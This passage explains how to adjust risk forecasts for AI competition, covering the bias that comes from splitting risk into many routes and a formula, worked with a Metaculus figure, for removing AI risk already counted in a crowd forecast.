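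A long list of routes can also inflate the total. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people tend to judge an event as more likely when they see it divided into specific possibilities. A forecaster who gave each of ten AI routes a 0.2% chance per year would reach a total of 2%, perhaps without believing that AI could add that much. Estimating the total for all new routes first and then dividing it among them would reveal the inconsistency.

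A forecaster who starts from a crowd forecast still has to remove the AI risk already in it. If AI only adds a new term, and q is again the weight that the crowd gives to AI competition, the crowd's forecast is F = B + q × n, and the baseline is:

B = F − q × n

With the June 2023 Metaculus forecast of 1.6% a year, q = 0.5 and n = 1%, the baseline is 1.1%, and the hazard in a world with AI competition is 2.1%. Adding the full 1% to the forecast instead of the baseline would give 2.6%.

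The formula can also show when someone disagrees with the Metaculus forecasters. If someone thinks AI competition would add 4% a year to the risk, the same weight of 0.5 gives a baseline of −0.4%, which is impossible. The forecasters must have thought either that the competition was less likely or that it would add much less.
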